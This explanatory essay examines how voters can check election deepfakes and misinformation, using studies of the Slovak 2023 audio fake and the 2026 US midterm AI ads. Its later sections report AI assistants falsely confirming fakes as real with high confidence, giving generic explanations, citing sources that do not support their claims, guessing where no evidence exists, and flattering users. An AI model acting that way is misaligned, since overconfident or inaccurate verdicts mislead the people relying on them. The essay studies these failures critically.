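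The reply is most convincing for recordings from an organisation with a reputation to lose. It is weaker for a recording on the reporter's phone or a bystander's clip. No editor can fire an anonymous bystander for faking a video, and people believed such clips largely because ordinary people had no way to fake them. Rini's worry seems right about those recordings, even if other evidence can make up for part of the loss.

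In the hospital example, once fakes were common, 180 true rumours and 240 false ones had a video. Suppose that in 90 of the true cases and 12 of the false ones, somebody comes forward under their own name, says that they filmed the video and answers questions. Then 88% of the 102 rumours with a named witness are true, compared with 28% of the 318 whose videos remain anonymous. Trusting only videos with a named witness would therefore mean discounting 90 genuine recordings, including those by nurses who kept quiet to protect their jobs.

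## Checking under time pressure during elections

Tracing a clip to the person who filmed it can take days, and a campaign may have only hours left. Voters have only a few seconds to check each post, and practice makes them quicker. But practice does little to help with a new clip, because reliable reports usually take hours to appear, so there may be nothing to find yet.

### Choosing what to ignore

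At Checker A's speed of about two minutes a website, someone who sees 100 posts in an evening and is willing to spend ten minutes checking can look into five of them and must ignore the other 95. In *Critical Ignoring as a Core Competence for Digital Citizens*, Kozyreva, Wineburg and colleagues (2023) use the term critical ignoring for the skill of choosing what to ignore in order to save attention for what matters. They recommend removing distractions in advance (by muting accounts, for example), looking up an unfamiliar source before spending time on its content, and not responding to people who post malicious material. Ignoring a post is a way of suspending judgment, since the viewer draws no conclusion from it.

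Checking is most worthwhile for posts the viewer would act on but is unsure about. The hospital rumour has a 43% chance of being true. Spreading a false story again counts as three times as bad as failing to share a true one, so if those losses are 3 and 1, not sharing the rumour has an expected loss of 0.43. If a two-minute check confirms 60% of true stories and wrongly confirms 5% of false ones, sharing only after confirmation has an expected loss of 0.26. The table repeats the calculation for a story the viewer hardly believes and one the viewer is almost sure of.

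| Chance that the story is true | Best choice without checking | Expected cost of that choice | Expected cost of sharing only after the check confirms it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | Don't share | 0.03 | 0.16 |
| 43% | Don't share | 0.43 | 0.26 |
| 97% | Share | 0.09 | 0.39 |

The check reduces errors only for the story in the middle row. For the other two, it would introduce more errors than it removed. This assumes that the first estimate is reasonable. A loyal supporter who is 97% sure of every story that flatters the party would never check any of them, so welcome stories are worth checking occasionally even when they feel certain.

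Most people have little to gain from checking most of the political posts they see, because they wouldn't share them and the posts couldn't change their vote.

### What hurry does to judgment

Bago, Rand and Pennycook (2020), in *Fake News, Fast and Slow*, had people judge the same headlines twice. For the first answer, participants had only a few seconds and had to hold something else in memory, to limit how much they could think. They could then reconsider for as long as they liked. They believed false headlines more in their quick answers than in their considered ones, while their belief in true headlines hardly changed. Their answers were equally divided along party lines in both rounds, so the extra thinking did not simply help them defend their own side.

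*Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias* (Sultan, Tump and colleagues, 2022) compared people who judged headlines with and without a time limit. People with a time limit were worse at telling true headlines from false ones, but they were no more biased toward answering "true" or "false".

The two results differ slightly. Suppose an unhurried reader accepts 70% of true headlines and 30% of false ones, a d′ of about 1.05. In the pattern Sultan and colleagues found, time pressure might change these rates to 65% and 35%, lowering d′ to 0.77 without shifting bias. In the pattern from the earlier experiment, the rates might become 70% and 38%, so d′ falls to 0.83 and the reader becomes slightly more accepting. In both cases, the hurried reader accepts more false headlines and doesn't become more cautious to compensate.

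In *Evaluation of news headlines in real-time*, Shevchenko and Reips designed a test closer to daily life by having people rate news on their smartphones throughout the day. Participants again rated false items as less accurate than true ones, but a time limit narrowed the gap. Items that felt familiar seemed more accurate, whether true or false.

People tend to believe a statement more when they have seen or heard it before, which psychologists call the truth effect. Nadarevic, Schnuerch and Stegemann (2021), in *Judging fast and slow*, found that time pressure does not increase this effect. Reading more slowly is therefore unlikely to make voters less inclined to believe a slogan they have heard twenty times.

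These experiments used headlines and other written statements, so applying their results to realistic video is an inference. A few extra seconds could still help a viewer remember that the politician was abroad that week or notice that the caption names no place, but looking longer at a perfect fake would not expose it.

### Waiting before believing or sharing

Waiting is the easiest habit to apply to a new clip, and it improves every search that follows. The table uses the earlier example of the politician shouting at the nurse in a crowded ward, with a starting probability of 43%. All the figures are invented, and the next-day ones are the same as before.

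| Time since the clip appeared | Chance of a reliable report if it happened | Chance of a reliable report if it didn't | Probability that it happened if the search finds none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten minutes | 1% | 0% | 43% |
| Three hours | 30% | 2% | 35% |
| Next day | 80% | 5% | 14% |

A search for news reports ten minutes after a clip appears almost always finds nothing, which doesn't help the viewer judge whether the clip is real. A lack of reports the next day is stronger evidence that it's fake. Someone who finds no reports in the first few minutes, concludes that the clip is fake and tells their friends so has made the same mistake as someone who shared it immediately.

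Waiting also slows the spread of a false clip. Suppose 1,000 people see it, 12% of them share it, and each sharer reaches ten new people. Each round then has 1.2 times as many viewers as the one before, and after ten rounds about 32,000 people have seen the clip. If a quarter of those sharers wait, find nothing to confirm it and decide not to share it, the multiplier falls to 0.9 and the total after ten rounds is below 7,000. A fairly small minority of patient people can therefore make a large difference, at least where the clip travels from person to person. Waiting does not limit the reach of a paid advertisement.

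Even a short pause may help. In an experiment in *Pausing to Consider Why a Headline Is True or False* (Fazio, 2020), people who first had to explain how they knew that a headline was true or false were less willing to share false headlines, but no less willing to share true ones. The benefit was weaker for headlines they had seen before, which fits the findings on familiarity. The experiment again used headlines, and it measured what people intended to share.

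Waiting is a bad habit when the claim is a warning, as with the floodwater in the valley, but few political clips are warnings. Learning a day late that a politician was rude to a nurse harms almost nobody, unless the election is the next day and people may vote before they find out.

### A recording released two days before a vote

Two days before Slovakia's parliamentary election of 30 September 2023, an audio recording spread on Facebook in which Michal Šimečka, the leader of the liberal party Progressive Slovakia, seemed to discuss how to rig the vote with Monika Tódová, a journalist. Both said that it was fake, and fact-checkers at the news agency AFP found signs of AI manipulation. But Slovak rules required the media and politicians to refrain from campaigning in the 48 hours before polling. The rules were meant to protect voters from last-minute influence, but they also made the recording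 harder to rebut.

Progressive Slovakia came second with about 18% of the vote, five points behind Smer, Robert Fico's party. *Beyond the Deepfake Hype* (De Nadal and Jančárik, 2024) finds little evidence that the recording decided the result, although some commentators called it the first election swung by a deepfake. The paper points instead to Slovaks' low trust in institutions and to politicians who had been spreading false claims for years.

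The size of the gap supports them. Even if every vote Progressive Slovakia lost had gone to Smer, the recording would have needed to move about 2.5% of voters, or roughly one in eight of the people who would otherwise have chosen Progressive Slovakia. That is possible, but it would be a very large effect for one recording to have in two days. Nobody can rule out a smaller effect, which could have changed the result of a closer election.

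A voter who heard the recording on the eve of the election could not wait for an investigation, and habits that rely on other people's reports were of little help. The conversation was supposedly private, so no bystander could confirm or refute it, and the two people on the recording would have denied it whether or not it was real.

The late timing was some evidence of forgery. Suppose 10% of genuine damaging recordings first appear in the last two days of a campaign, but 40% of forged ones do, because forgers want to leave no time for a reply. A late appearance then has a likelihood ratio of 0.25, which would lower the probability that a recording is genuine from 43% to 16%. The true ratio may be closer to 1, since people with genuine recordings also like to release them when they will do the most damage. Voters who disregard everything released on the last evening will sometimes miss a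 real scandal, but if all voters did this, forgers would gain nothing by releasing recordings then.

### AI advertisements in the 2026 midterms

The midterm elections of 3 November 2026 were the first in the United States in which campaigns used generated video on a large scale. In the 2024 campaign, the Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, had found less than $50,000 of spending on ads made or enhanced with AI. Its *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) reports 33 such ads with about $20 million of spending by May, and 164 ads with just under $80 million by 4 September. Spending had reached $137 million by the project's 15 October release, *GOP Lead in Senate Spending Narrows* (2026). Greenwood (2026), in *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads*, adds that this covered 220 ads in 34 states, 81%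 of them from Republican advertisers and 12% from Democrats. After the vote, Deck (2026), in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, gave a higher total and a Republican share of 90%.

These sums are large, but AI ads were a small part of what voters saw. In the two weeks to 11 October, the two sides together spent $463 million on Senate races alone, more than three times what the project had traced to AI ads over the whole campaign. Not every ad counted as "made or enhanced with AI" was deceptive, because the count includes open caricature as well as deepfakes.

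The count can also miss convincing fakes, as any search for visible faults can. The project's staff looked for AI disclaimers, followed news reports and watched for AI visuals in the ads. In the Wesleyan Media Project's *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion*, co-director Michael Franz explained that they could catch obvious deepfakes, such as one of Barack Obama patting a candidate on the back, but missed subtler uses. An ad with perfect footage and no disclaimer would probably be counted only if a journalist had reported it. Only 27% of the 220 ads carried a disclaimer, and only 30 states require them.

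The best-known deepfake of the campaign came from Ken Paxton, the Republican candidate for the Senate in Texas. *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (Walker, 2026) describes an ad in which a realistic AI version of his Democratic opponent, James Talarico, makes controversial statements about sex, God and Christianity. Talarico had made remarks like these, but the ad combined them, changed some of the wording and dropped some of the context. Months earlier, according to the fact-checking site PolitiFact, the group Citizens for Sanity had posted ads in which a lifelike Talarico said similar things in scenes that never happened.

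The Paxton ad is hard to check because calling it simply real or fake is misleading. A viewer who spots the AI may wrongly conclude that Talarico never said anything of the kind, while one who searches for the remarks and finds some of them may wrongly conclude that the ad quotes him accurately. An adequate check requires finding each original statement and reading it in context, which takes far longer than two minutes. A voter without that much time can reasonably treat the ad as Paxton's description of Talarico's views and give it the same weight as any other attack by an opponent.

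Talarico answered the attacks with ads of his own. In one, described by Shuham (2026) in *AI ad mocks Talarico as Bible-defacing radical. Dems bet it will backfire*, he walks among television sets playing the attacks and denies several of their claims. Another carried the line "Made by humans, not AI". Talarico, who won, was one of the most deepfaked candidates of the election, according to Javaid (2026) in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*. Javaid also reports that Republican strategists, after heavy losses, think campaigns are still learning how to use the technology.

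We can learn little about the ads' effect from his victory, just as we could learn little about the Slovak recording's effect from Šimečka's defeat. The Republicans paid for most of the AI ads and lost up and down the ballot, but without the ads they might have lost by more or by less. An election result can't separate an ad's effect from everything else that moved voters that year. Showing the ad to some voters and not to others, then comparing the two groups, would give a better estimate.

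Future ads may also be harder to check because they may be targeted more narrowly. The broadcast *Postmortem of AI ads* (Javaid, 2026) reports that the data AI companies gathered during the campaign will help them serve ads to very specific audiences. If only a few hundred people see an ad, a fact-checker is less likely to be among them, and a voter who searches for it may find nothing.

### Asking the channel that would know

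Many of the fakes in the last days of the campaign were cheaper than Paxton's ad and easier to refute. Newsroom America's *Lead Stories Flags AI-Generated Fake TV News Clips and Fabricated Trump Post* (2026) appeared two days before the vote and summarises a week of fact-checks by the site Lead Stories.

| The fake | What refuted it |
|---|---|
| A news clip from the station WABI, in which the Maine politician Troy Jackson had threatened to cut staff in half with an axe | The station's general manager said that WABI had not produced, aired or authorised it |
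| A news clip from the station Cleveland 19, in which former staffers accused the Ohio Senate candidate Sherrod Brown of sexual assault | The station's website had no such report, and neither did news searches |
| A post by Donald Trump declaring victory in the midterms | Neither his account nor an archive of his posts contained it |
| A story that Pennsylvania election workers had confessed to destroying Trump ballots | It came from a Facebook page in the category "comedian", and copies had lost that clue |

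An automated detector also rated the voices in both television clips as AI-generated, but voters didn't need it, because each clip claimed to come from an organisation with a public record of its broadcasts. A forger who imitates a newsreader perfectly still can't put the story on the station's own website. The Cleveland clip, which NewsGuard had linked to a Russian influence operation, was as easy to check this way as an amateur's would have been.

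The Trump post celebrated winning every Senate seat. Anyone who remembered that only some seats are up for election in any one year could tell it was false without leaving the page.

As with news reports, a missing record is strong evidence against a claim only if a true claim would have left one, such as a station's broadcast or an official's post. Voters can check a campaign's own channel to find out whether it issued a leaflet or cancelled a rally, but not whether the candidate said something shameful in private. The campaign would deny that either way, and the liar's dividend makes such denials easier to believe. Slovak voters who checked Šimečka's website would have learned only that he objected.

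The best source for checking claims about when, where and how to vote is the election office, which in the United States means the state or local office. In *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* (Hendrix, 2026), Larry Norden of the Brennan Center, a research and advocacy institute on democracy and law, explains that states and local governments run elections and that the federal government has cut back its support for them, including its help in spreading accurate information. Norden also accuses the administration itself of repeating falsehoods about elections. Voters should look up the office's address or number independently, as they would when calling back a bank, rather than use a link in the message. Chatbots are a poor way to judge the clip itself, since most of those the Brennan Center tested could not recognise AI-made media, according to Ahmed.

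It is less clear how quickly corrections reached voters than how they worked. EconoTimes' *Brennan Center Finds Only One Company Improved Election Safeguards* (2026) cites NewsGuard's count of 32 false claims about the midterms, which had appeared 432 times across 12 platforms by 26 October. Not all of the claims involved AI, and the count doesn't measure how many voters saw a claim or how many of them also saw the correction. A weekly roundup two days before polling is useful to reporters and to voters who look for it, but it can't cover a fake that appears on the last evening.

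### Warnings issued beforehand

If a correction can't arrive in time, an election office or a newsroom can try to warn people before a fake spreads, but the content of the warning matters a great deal. General notices about deepfakes, like those Ternovski and colleagues tested, also make people doubt genuine videos.

A factual warning can do better. Suppose a county announces, weeks ahead, that it never texts voters about a change of polling place. On the last day, a voter receives such a text, which they would otherwise have thought 20% likely to be genuine. If the county breaks its rule for one real change in a hundred, and forgers always use texts, the likelihood ratio is 0.01 and the probability falls to about 0.25%. The voter doesn't have to inspect the message or search for anything. The announcement also doesn't reduce trust in the county's letters and website.

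Carey, Fogarty and colleagues (2025) tested a related approach in *Prebunking and Credible Source Corrections Increase Election Credibility*. They told people in the United States and Brazil how elections are kept secure before showing them claims of fraud, which raised their confidence in the elections. The effect seems to have come from the facts, because a version without the explicit forewarning about misleading claims worked at least as well. The experiments concerned beliefs about fraud and used written messages, so they only indirectly support warning people about a forged video.

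Such warnings require someone to predict the lie. Officials can foresee false claims about polling places and dates because these appear at every election. Nobody could have told Slovak voters which politician would be faked or what the invented conversation would be about, but a newsroom could have told them to expect an unverifiable recording during the 48-hour pre-election silence.

Labels on the ad itself reach viewers along with the video. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* describes research by the foundation of the American Association of Political Consultants, which added AI disclaimers to a mix of real and fake videos. Viewers distrusted a video significantly more when it carried a disclaimer. That distrust is useful for fakes but misplaced for real videos, so the result is better evidence that labels influence viewers than that viewers can use them well.

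### Fakes that people know are fake

A deepfake may still influence people who believe a warning that it is fake. In three experiments for *The Continued Influence of AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Despite Transparency Warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky showed participants a deepfake of somebody confessing to a crime or a moral offence. Some participants first read an explicit warning that the video was fake. Participants then answered questions about the person's guilt. Most of those who had read the warning still relied on the confession to some extent, including people who said they believed the warning.

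A fabricated confession is no evidence of guilt, so in principle participants' answers should have matched those of people who had never seen it. Clark and Lewandowsky allow that some participants may have taken the questions to be about the story in the video, much as a viewer can say who committed the murder in a film. This less worrying explanation would mean that the measured effect is exaggerated, but it fits less well with the experiments mentioned earlier, in which deepfakes harmed politicians' reputations among viewers who had recognised the videos as fake.

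Cailin O'Connor, a philosopher whom Walker interviewed about the Paxton ad, expects something similar from campaign fakes. She argues that people who see a public figure do something bad may keep the negative feeling even when they know it didn't happen. This effect is hard to separate from ordinary persuasion in the Paxton ad, because Talarico had made some of the remarks. A voter who recognised the AI and still thought less of him might have been responding to his actual views.

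Advertisers also run a risk. In a survey that Greenwood cites, 95% of likely voters called it unacceptable for a campaign to make a video of an opponent saying something they never said. Talarico's replies tried to turn that disapproval against Paxton. But a voter may disapprove of the person who made a fake and still think worse of the person in it.

If a deepfake still influences viewers after they learn it is fake, spotting it comes too late, and not watching it may protect them better. A voter who hears about a shocking clip can first read a written account of it, preferably one that opens with what is known to be true. The advantage of reading is a guess, because written falsehoods also have lasting effects and none of these experiments compared reading about a deepfake with watching it. Reading first takes little effort and saves the two minutes.

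## How accurate AI assistants are as checkers

A voter who doesn't have two minutes to do the check can have an AI assistant do it, meaning a chatbot or search summary built on a language model. Two in five Americans said in a recent survey that they had used AI to look up election information, according to *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026).

People ask assistants two different questions about a clip. When asked "is this file AI-made?", an assistant examines the picture or sound for artifacts, much as a viewer would, and some products also read marks that a generator has left in the file. When asked "did this happen?", it usually searches the web, reads some of the pages it finds and summarizes them with links. Better generators make the inspection harder but don't affect the search, which fails mainly when there is little reliable material to find. Someone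 who types "is this real?" may get either kind of answer without noticing which.

### Asked whether a file is AI-made

In 2025, people looking for Elizaldy Co, a former Philippine lawmaker charged in a corruption case, found a picture that seemed to show him in Portugal. They asked Google's AI mode about it, and it answered that the picture was authentic. AFP (2025) reports that its fact-checkers traced the creator and established that Google's own AI had generated the image.

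The Brennan Center found the same weakness in tests it ran between February and August 2026. Its researchers used AI tools to make election fakes, including a government memo about millions of ineligible voters and a depiction of a raid on a voter registration drive, then asked chatbots whether the fakes were authentic. According to Ahmed, most chatbots got it wrong, even with images they had generated themselves. Norden told Hendrix that in some answers, chatbots credited the fake photographs to real people or linked them to real events.

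Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026) measured the weakness more precisely in *Can You Trust What You See?*. They collected 200 genuine photographs of the kind people send to insurers and online shops, such as dented cars, rotten food and receipts. GPT-4o described each one, and six image generators made 1,200 fakes from the descriptions. Four AI models judged all 1,400 images, and 136 people without forensic training judged 20 images each, half of them fake.

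| Judge | Overall accuracy | Real photos accepted | Fakes caught, all six generators | Fakes caught, Gemini 3 Pro Image only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64.8% | 64.2% | 65.4% | 48.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 63.8% | 100% | 57.8% | 14.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60.4% | 100% | 53.8% | 7.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 42.1% | 100% | 32.4% | 1.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 41.9% | 100% | 32.2% | 1.5% |

Comparing the overall accuracy of the two Gemini models with that of the people is misleading, even though the figures are similar. The people saw equal numbers of real and fake images, but six in seven of the images the models judged were fake. All four models leaned heavily towards answering "real", which lowered their scores on this mix. With equal numbers of real and fake images, Gemini 3 Flash would have scored 79%.

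The models never called a genuine photograph fake, so their "AI-made" verdicts are much stronger evidence than their "real" verdicts. Gemini 3 Flash made no false alarms on 200 photographs, so its true false-alarm rate is probably below 1.5%. An "AI-made" verdict from it is therefore at least about 38 times as likely for a fake as for a genuine photograph. If a picture is equally likely to be real or fake beforehand, a "real" verdict from Gemini 3 Flash raises the probability that it is real to about 70%. If the suspected generator is Gemini 3 Pro Image, the figure is only 54%, and with GPT-5.1 as the judge it is barely above 50%.

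The models' stated confidence did not help identify wrong verdicts. GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-VL rated their confidence at 6 or 7 on a scale from 1 to 7 in 87% to 100% of their answers. GPT-5.1 was right 65% of the time at level 5 and 29% of the time at level 7. People's accuracy rose with their confidence, from about 30% at level 2 to 82% at level 7.

The models' explanations were often generic too. When GPT-5.1 judged an image to be real, 96% of its explanations used stock phrases, such as "textures look natural", that would fit almost any photograph. The share was 79% for Qwen3-VL, 45% for each Gemini model and 14% for people. One fake showed burnt toast on a plate with freshly diced tomatoes. A participant rejected it as implausible because nobody would serve burnt food that way. All four models accepted it with a confidence of 6 or 7, and their explanations covered only how the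 picture looked. GPT-5.1, for example, cited the natural look of the food and the lighting.

Asking a second chatbot helps less than it seems to, because the models often miss the same fakes. If the four models' errors had been independent, all four would have missed about 10% of the fakes. But all four missed 38.8%, so four matching "real" verdicts are only slightly stronger evidence than one.

These models date from around the end of 2025, and newer ones may do better. In the July 2026 portrait test described earlier, the best AI model did better than people in their twenties, but the portraits came from year-old generators. Tan and colleagues' models also did well on their two easiest generators, catching 86% of the fakes from Hunyuan Image 3.0 and 98% from Qwen-Image-Plus. The portrait result could therefore come from better models, easier fakes or both.

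### Reading marks instead of pixels

If a file contains provenance data, an assistant can check that instead of judging by appearance. Since 2 August 2026, California's AI Transparency Act has required large AI companies to put this data in the images their tools generate and to offer the public a free detection tool. But most chatbots don't check for this data, according to *Chatbots Still Bad at Spotting AI-Generated Images Despite New Law* (Ahmed, 2026).

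Gemini was the exception when the Brennan Center tested chatbots again after the law took effect. Norden told Hendrix that it read the metadata, identified AI images better than before, and gave more cautious answers. It reported whether it had found a mark and advised the user to check other sources too, which is the right way to treat a missing mark. One company's tool may not be able to read another company's marks, so a user may have to try several. Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools*, which covers thirteen companies, concludes that the tools need work.

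Specialised detectors are not a simple substitute for AI assistants. Tan and colleagues tested three older detectors on the same images, and the best caught 9.2% of the fakes. Other detectors wrongly flag real images. Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez (2026), in *Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users*, tested five leading tools, which called authentic images AI-made 13.33% of the time on average. One did so 40% of the time. Even if a tool with the average false-alarm rate caught every fake, its "AI-made" verdict would have a likelihood ratio of only 7.5. A politician embarrassed by a genuine photograph could try detectors until one called it fake.

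### Asked whether an event happened

Assistants did considerably better with written claims. In the Brennan Center's tests, researchers posed as people sympathetic to election conspiracy theories and kept pressing six chatbots to agree with them. The chatbots rejected every theory. Norden had feared they would agree, because chatbots tend to flatter their users. They did praise the questioners' patriotism while contradicting them.

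The details were less reliable than the conclusions. Half of the responses contained an inaccuracy or a bad citation, and a third contained a factual error. When asked whether someone could rig an election by bribing one election worker, Claude correctly rejected the idea but added that officials count ballots only when party observers are present, which no state requires. Many of the broken links led to government pages that the current administration had taken down.

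NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* describes a test of 15 newer false stories, which Russia, China, Iran or their supporters had spread since December 2025. NPR and NewsGuard chose the stories and wrote two questions about each, a neutral one ("did this happen?") and one that assumed the story was true ("why did this happen?"). In mid-July 2026, researchers put all 30 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude, each with web access. NPR named the products, so the results apply to whatever model each was running at the time.

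Chatbots debunked falsehoods about three quarters of the time. An answer counted as a debunk only if it challenged the falsehood at the start, analysed it accurately in the body and reached the right conclusion. When asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had shelled, all six chatbots corrected the false premise.

Meta AI gave a typical muddled answer when asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed illegally in France after medical treatment. It attributed the claim to the French magazine Le Point, but the false story came from a video impersonating the magazine, which had never reported it. Meta AI didn't mention until the sixth paragraph that no official source had confirmed the number.

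NPR also compared the chatbots with search summaries, the AI-written answers that appear above ordinary search results. Overall, the summaries debunked most of the falsehoods, but fewer than the chatbots did. Google's AI Overview debunked most of them, Bing's summaries failed on most, and DuckDuckGo's fell in between. Google objected that the questions were rare and that many of the "failed" answers gave useful context and links.

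Search summaries failed to challenge falsehoods most often, followed by ordinary search results and then chatbots. A page of search results passed if it included at least one relevant link that didn't simply repeat the falsehood, whether or not a reader would have chosen that link. This rule favored search results, which makes the chatbots' lead over them more convincing. But one of the four search engines was Russia's Yandex, which may have made the search results look worse than those most Americans see.

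The NPR test used only false stories and the Brennan Center test used only false theories, so an assistant that rejected everything would have had a perfect score on both. The tests measure how well assistants resist falsehoods, but not how well they tell true claims from false ones.

The 2026 results are probably an improvement on 2025. In August 2025, NewsGuard found that the ten leading chatbots repeated false claims about the news in 35% of their answers, up from 18% a year earlier, as The Decoder reported. Rates ranged from 10% for Claude to 57% for Inflection's chatbot, with ChatGPT at 40%. Over the same year, the share of questions they declined to answer fell from 31% to zero, because companies had connected them to live web search. NPR tested fewer chatbots on different claims, so the results are only roughly comparable.

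### The pages behind the answer

The accuracy of an assistant that searches the web depends on the pages it finds and how well it summarizes them. Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2025) tested both in *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants*. They took 100 claims that fact-checkers had already examined, on health, climate change, US politics, the war in Ukraine and local matters. They put each claim to four assistants in six wordings, some written as if by a user checking the claim and others as if by a user who already believed it. They rated the cited websites mainly with Media Bias/Fact Check, a service that grades news outlets, and used an AI model to check whether the cited pages supported each factual statement in the answers.

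| Assistant | Sources per answer | Rated sources that were credible | Answers citing a disinformation site | Factual statements that the cited pages supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14 | 75% | 14% | 83% |
| GPT-5 | 20 | 71% | 15% | 85% |
| Perplexity | 6 | 86% | 3.5% | 86% |
| Qwen Chat | 8 | 80% | 4% | 74% |

Sources that the researchers classed as unreliable made up only about 2% of GPT-5's citations. But its answers averaged 20 sources each, so disinformation sites still appeared in 15% of them. Citations to disinformation sites were most common for the Ukraine claims, with about 130 across all the assistants. Roughly three quarters of those sites had ties to Russian propaganda.

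How the user framed the claim made little difference. Unreliable sources made up 1.8% of GPT-4o's citations when the user was checking a claim and 2.7% when the user believed it. Perplexity's figures barely changed.

Even when an AI assistant's answer includes many links, the linked pages may not support it. Between 14% and 26% of the factual statements lacked support in the pages the assistants cited. NPR mentions a similar finding from researchers at Washington University in St. Louis, who could not find support in the cited sources for about one in nine factual claims in Google's AI Overviews. Most of those unsupported claims had no citation, and a small fraction were fabricated.

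In only 58 of 600 conversations, GPT-5 switched by itself to a slower "thinking" mode. In those conversations, 86% of its rated sources were credible, compared with 70% in the rest. Because the system selected these conversations, differences in the questions may explain part of the gap.

Perplexity had the most credible sources in this comparison, but it repeated false claims 47% of the time in NewsGuard's August 2025 test, the second-worst result. The results probably differ because NewsGuard asked about claims in the current news, while Vykopal and colleagues mostly used long-standing claims, for which fact-checks were easy to find. About 80% of Perplexity's answers in their test cited at least one fact-checker.

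Local claims were harder for all four assistants. Credible sources supported 81% to 87% of the statements about health but only 53% to 67% of those about local matters, which would include a rumour about a politician in a county hospital.

### Events that nobody has written about yet

Reliable web pages were scarce for many questions about the US midterms. Schaul and Duncan describe a Washington Post test in which six chatbots produced more than 3,000 voter guides for addresses in every US county. ChatGPT listed a Senate race in Missouri that didn't exist, and Claude listed local politicians in Wyoming as candidates for federal office. Many of the errors came from websites that seemed to be partly AI-written.

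Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), summarising an NPR report, describes a study of seven assistants in which 13.9% of answers about how to vote were outdated or wrong. In 5.9% of answers, the error could have led someone to miss a deadline or go on the wrong day. Claude gave wrong or outdated information about one time in three, although it had been the most resistant to false news in August 2025, so an assistant's record on propaganda appears to be a poor guide to its accuracy on registration deadlines. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings.

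An assistant that finds nothing useful can either say so or guess. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* benchmark measures this choice by asking factual questions and penalising wrong answers more than declining to answer. The firm defines a model's hallucination rate as the share of wrong answers among the questions it failed to answer correctly. In late October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) released a revised version with new questions, after removing those that had become too easy or that it had made public.

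The model that knows the most facts doesn't necessarily get the best score. Before Claude Fable 5.2 came out, Claude Fable 5.1 answered the largest share of questions correctly, 67%, and scored 43 on the benchmark. GPT-6 Astra answered fewer correctly but scored 44, presumably because it gave fewer wrong answers. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra second to Claude Fable 5.2, both in the firm's overall comparison of models and in the number of facts it gets right. The overall comparison gives factual accuracy twice as much weight as avoiding guesses, so a high rank doesn't mean that a model rarely guesses.

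The table compares two imaginary assistants on 100 questions. One guesses on 60% of the questions it can't answer correctly and the other on 5%. All the figures are invented.

| | Guesses on 60% | Guesses on 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 65 | 40 |
| Wrong answers | 21 | 3 |
| No answer | 14 | 57 |
| Share of its answers that are correct | 76% | 93% |

The assistant that often guesses gives more correct answers, which suits someone who can check them. The cautious one is more useful to someone who will act on the answer directly. Caution alone isn't enough, though, since the lowest hallucination rate on the benchmark, 1%, belongs to MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model that presumably declines to answer most questions.

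The benchmark tests recall of established facts, so applying its results to new events is an extrapolation. An assistant with web access can look up much of what its model doesn't know, but ten minutes after the hospital clip appears, there is nothing to look up yet. If the frequent guesser in the table treated new clips as it treats questions it can't answer, it would give an unfounded verdict on 60 of every 100, compared with 5 for the cautious assistant.

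Such a guess does harm because it looks like a finding. Suppose that, for events with plenty of coverage, an assistant confirms 90% of true stories and 25% of false ones. Its confirmation then has a likelihood ratio of 3.6, enough to raise the viewer's probability that the politician shouted at the nurse from 43% to 73%. Ten minutes after the clip appears, the assistant's answer can only be based on the caption and how likely the story sounds. The caption is the same whether the story is true or false, and the viewer has already allowed for how likely it sounds, so the ratio is about 1 and the probability should stay at 43%. A viewer who can't tell that the assistant is guessing will still raise it to 73%.

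## Whether AI assistants strengthen or replace people's own checking

Someone who asks an assistant about the hospital clip might open the patient interview it finds, read it, and decide what to believe, or they might read "yes, this happened" and stop there. An assistant strengthens people's checking if they check better with it and still check better when they later work without it, and it replaces their checking if they just accept its verdict.

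### What an experiment has to measure

An AI assistant that strengthens people's own checking can look the same in an experiment as one that replaces it. The table gives invented accuracy figures for two groups of people who judge 60% of posts correctly on their own.

| Situation | Assistant that supports | Assistant that replaces |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant is right | 80% | 90% |
| The assistant is wrong | 58% | 15% |
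| Two weeks later, without the assistant | 70% | 60% |

Suppose one assistant strengthens people's own checking and another replaces it. If both are right 80% of the time, the two groups of users average 75.6% and 75% accuracy. An experiment that reported only average accuracy would make the assistants look equally good, and one in which the assistants gave only right answers would make the one that replaces checking look better. To tell them apart, researchers have to include wrong answers on purpose and test people again after taking the tool away. The later test also needs a control group, because people often improve with practice.

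Several recent experiments included wrong answers. None of those described here tested people again days later.

### People who always check and people who never do

Checking a chatbot's answer with a search engine takes only a click or two. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) tested whether people do it. They gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, each shown with a chatbot's answer, and half of those answers were wrong. For example, when asked which single man-eating animal has killed the most people, the chatbot might name the mosquito instead of a tigress that hunted in Nepal and India. Participants could click a button to open a Google search, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

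Most people opened ordinary web pages, meaning pages other than chatbots or AI summaries, either for all six questions (82 people) or for none (63). Whether someone checked depended mainly on the person and hardly at all on the question. People who trusted chatbots more checked less, and that trust made them more accurate when the chatbot was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

Opening ordinary web pages did not predict better answers. One reason may be that Yazan and colleagues chose questions on which the web itself is misleading. Wikipedia, for example, wrongly ranked Venezuela above Colombia for plant diversity, and the chatbot made the same mistake. Many participants said they relied on agreement between sources, but a page and a chatbot that share a mistake do not independently confirm each other.

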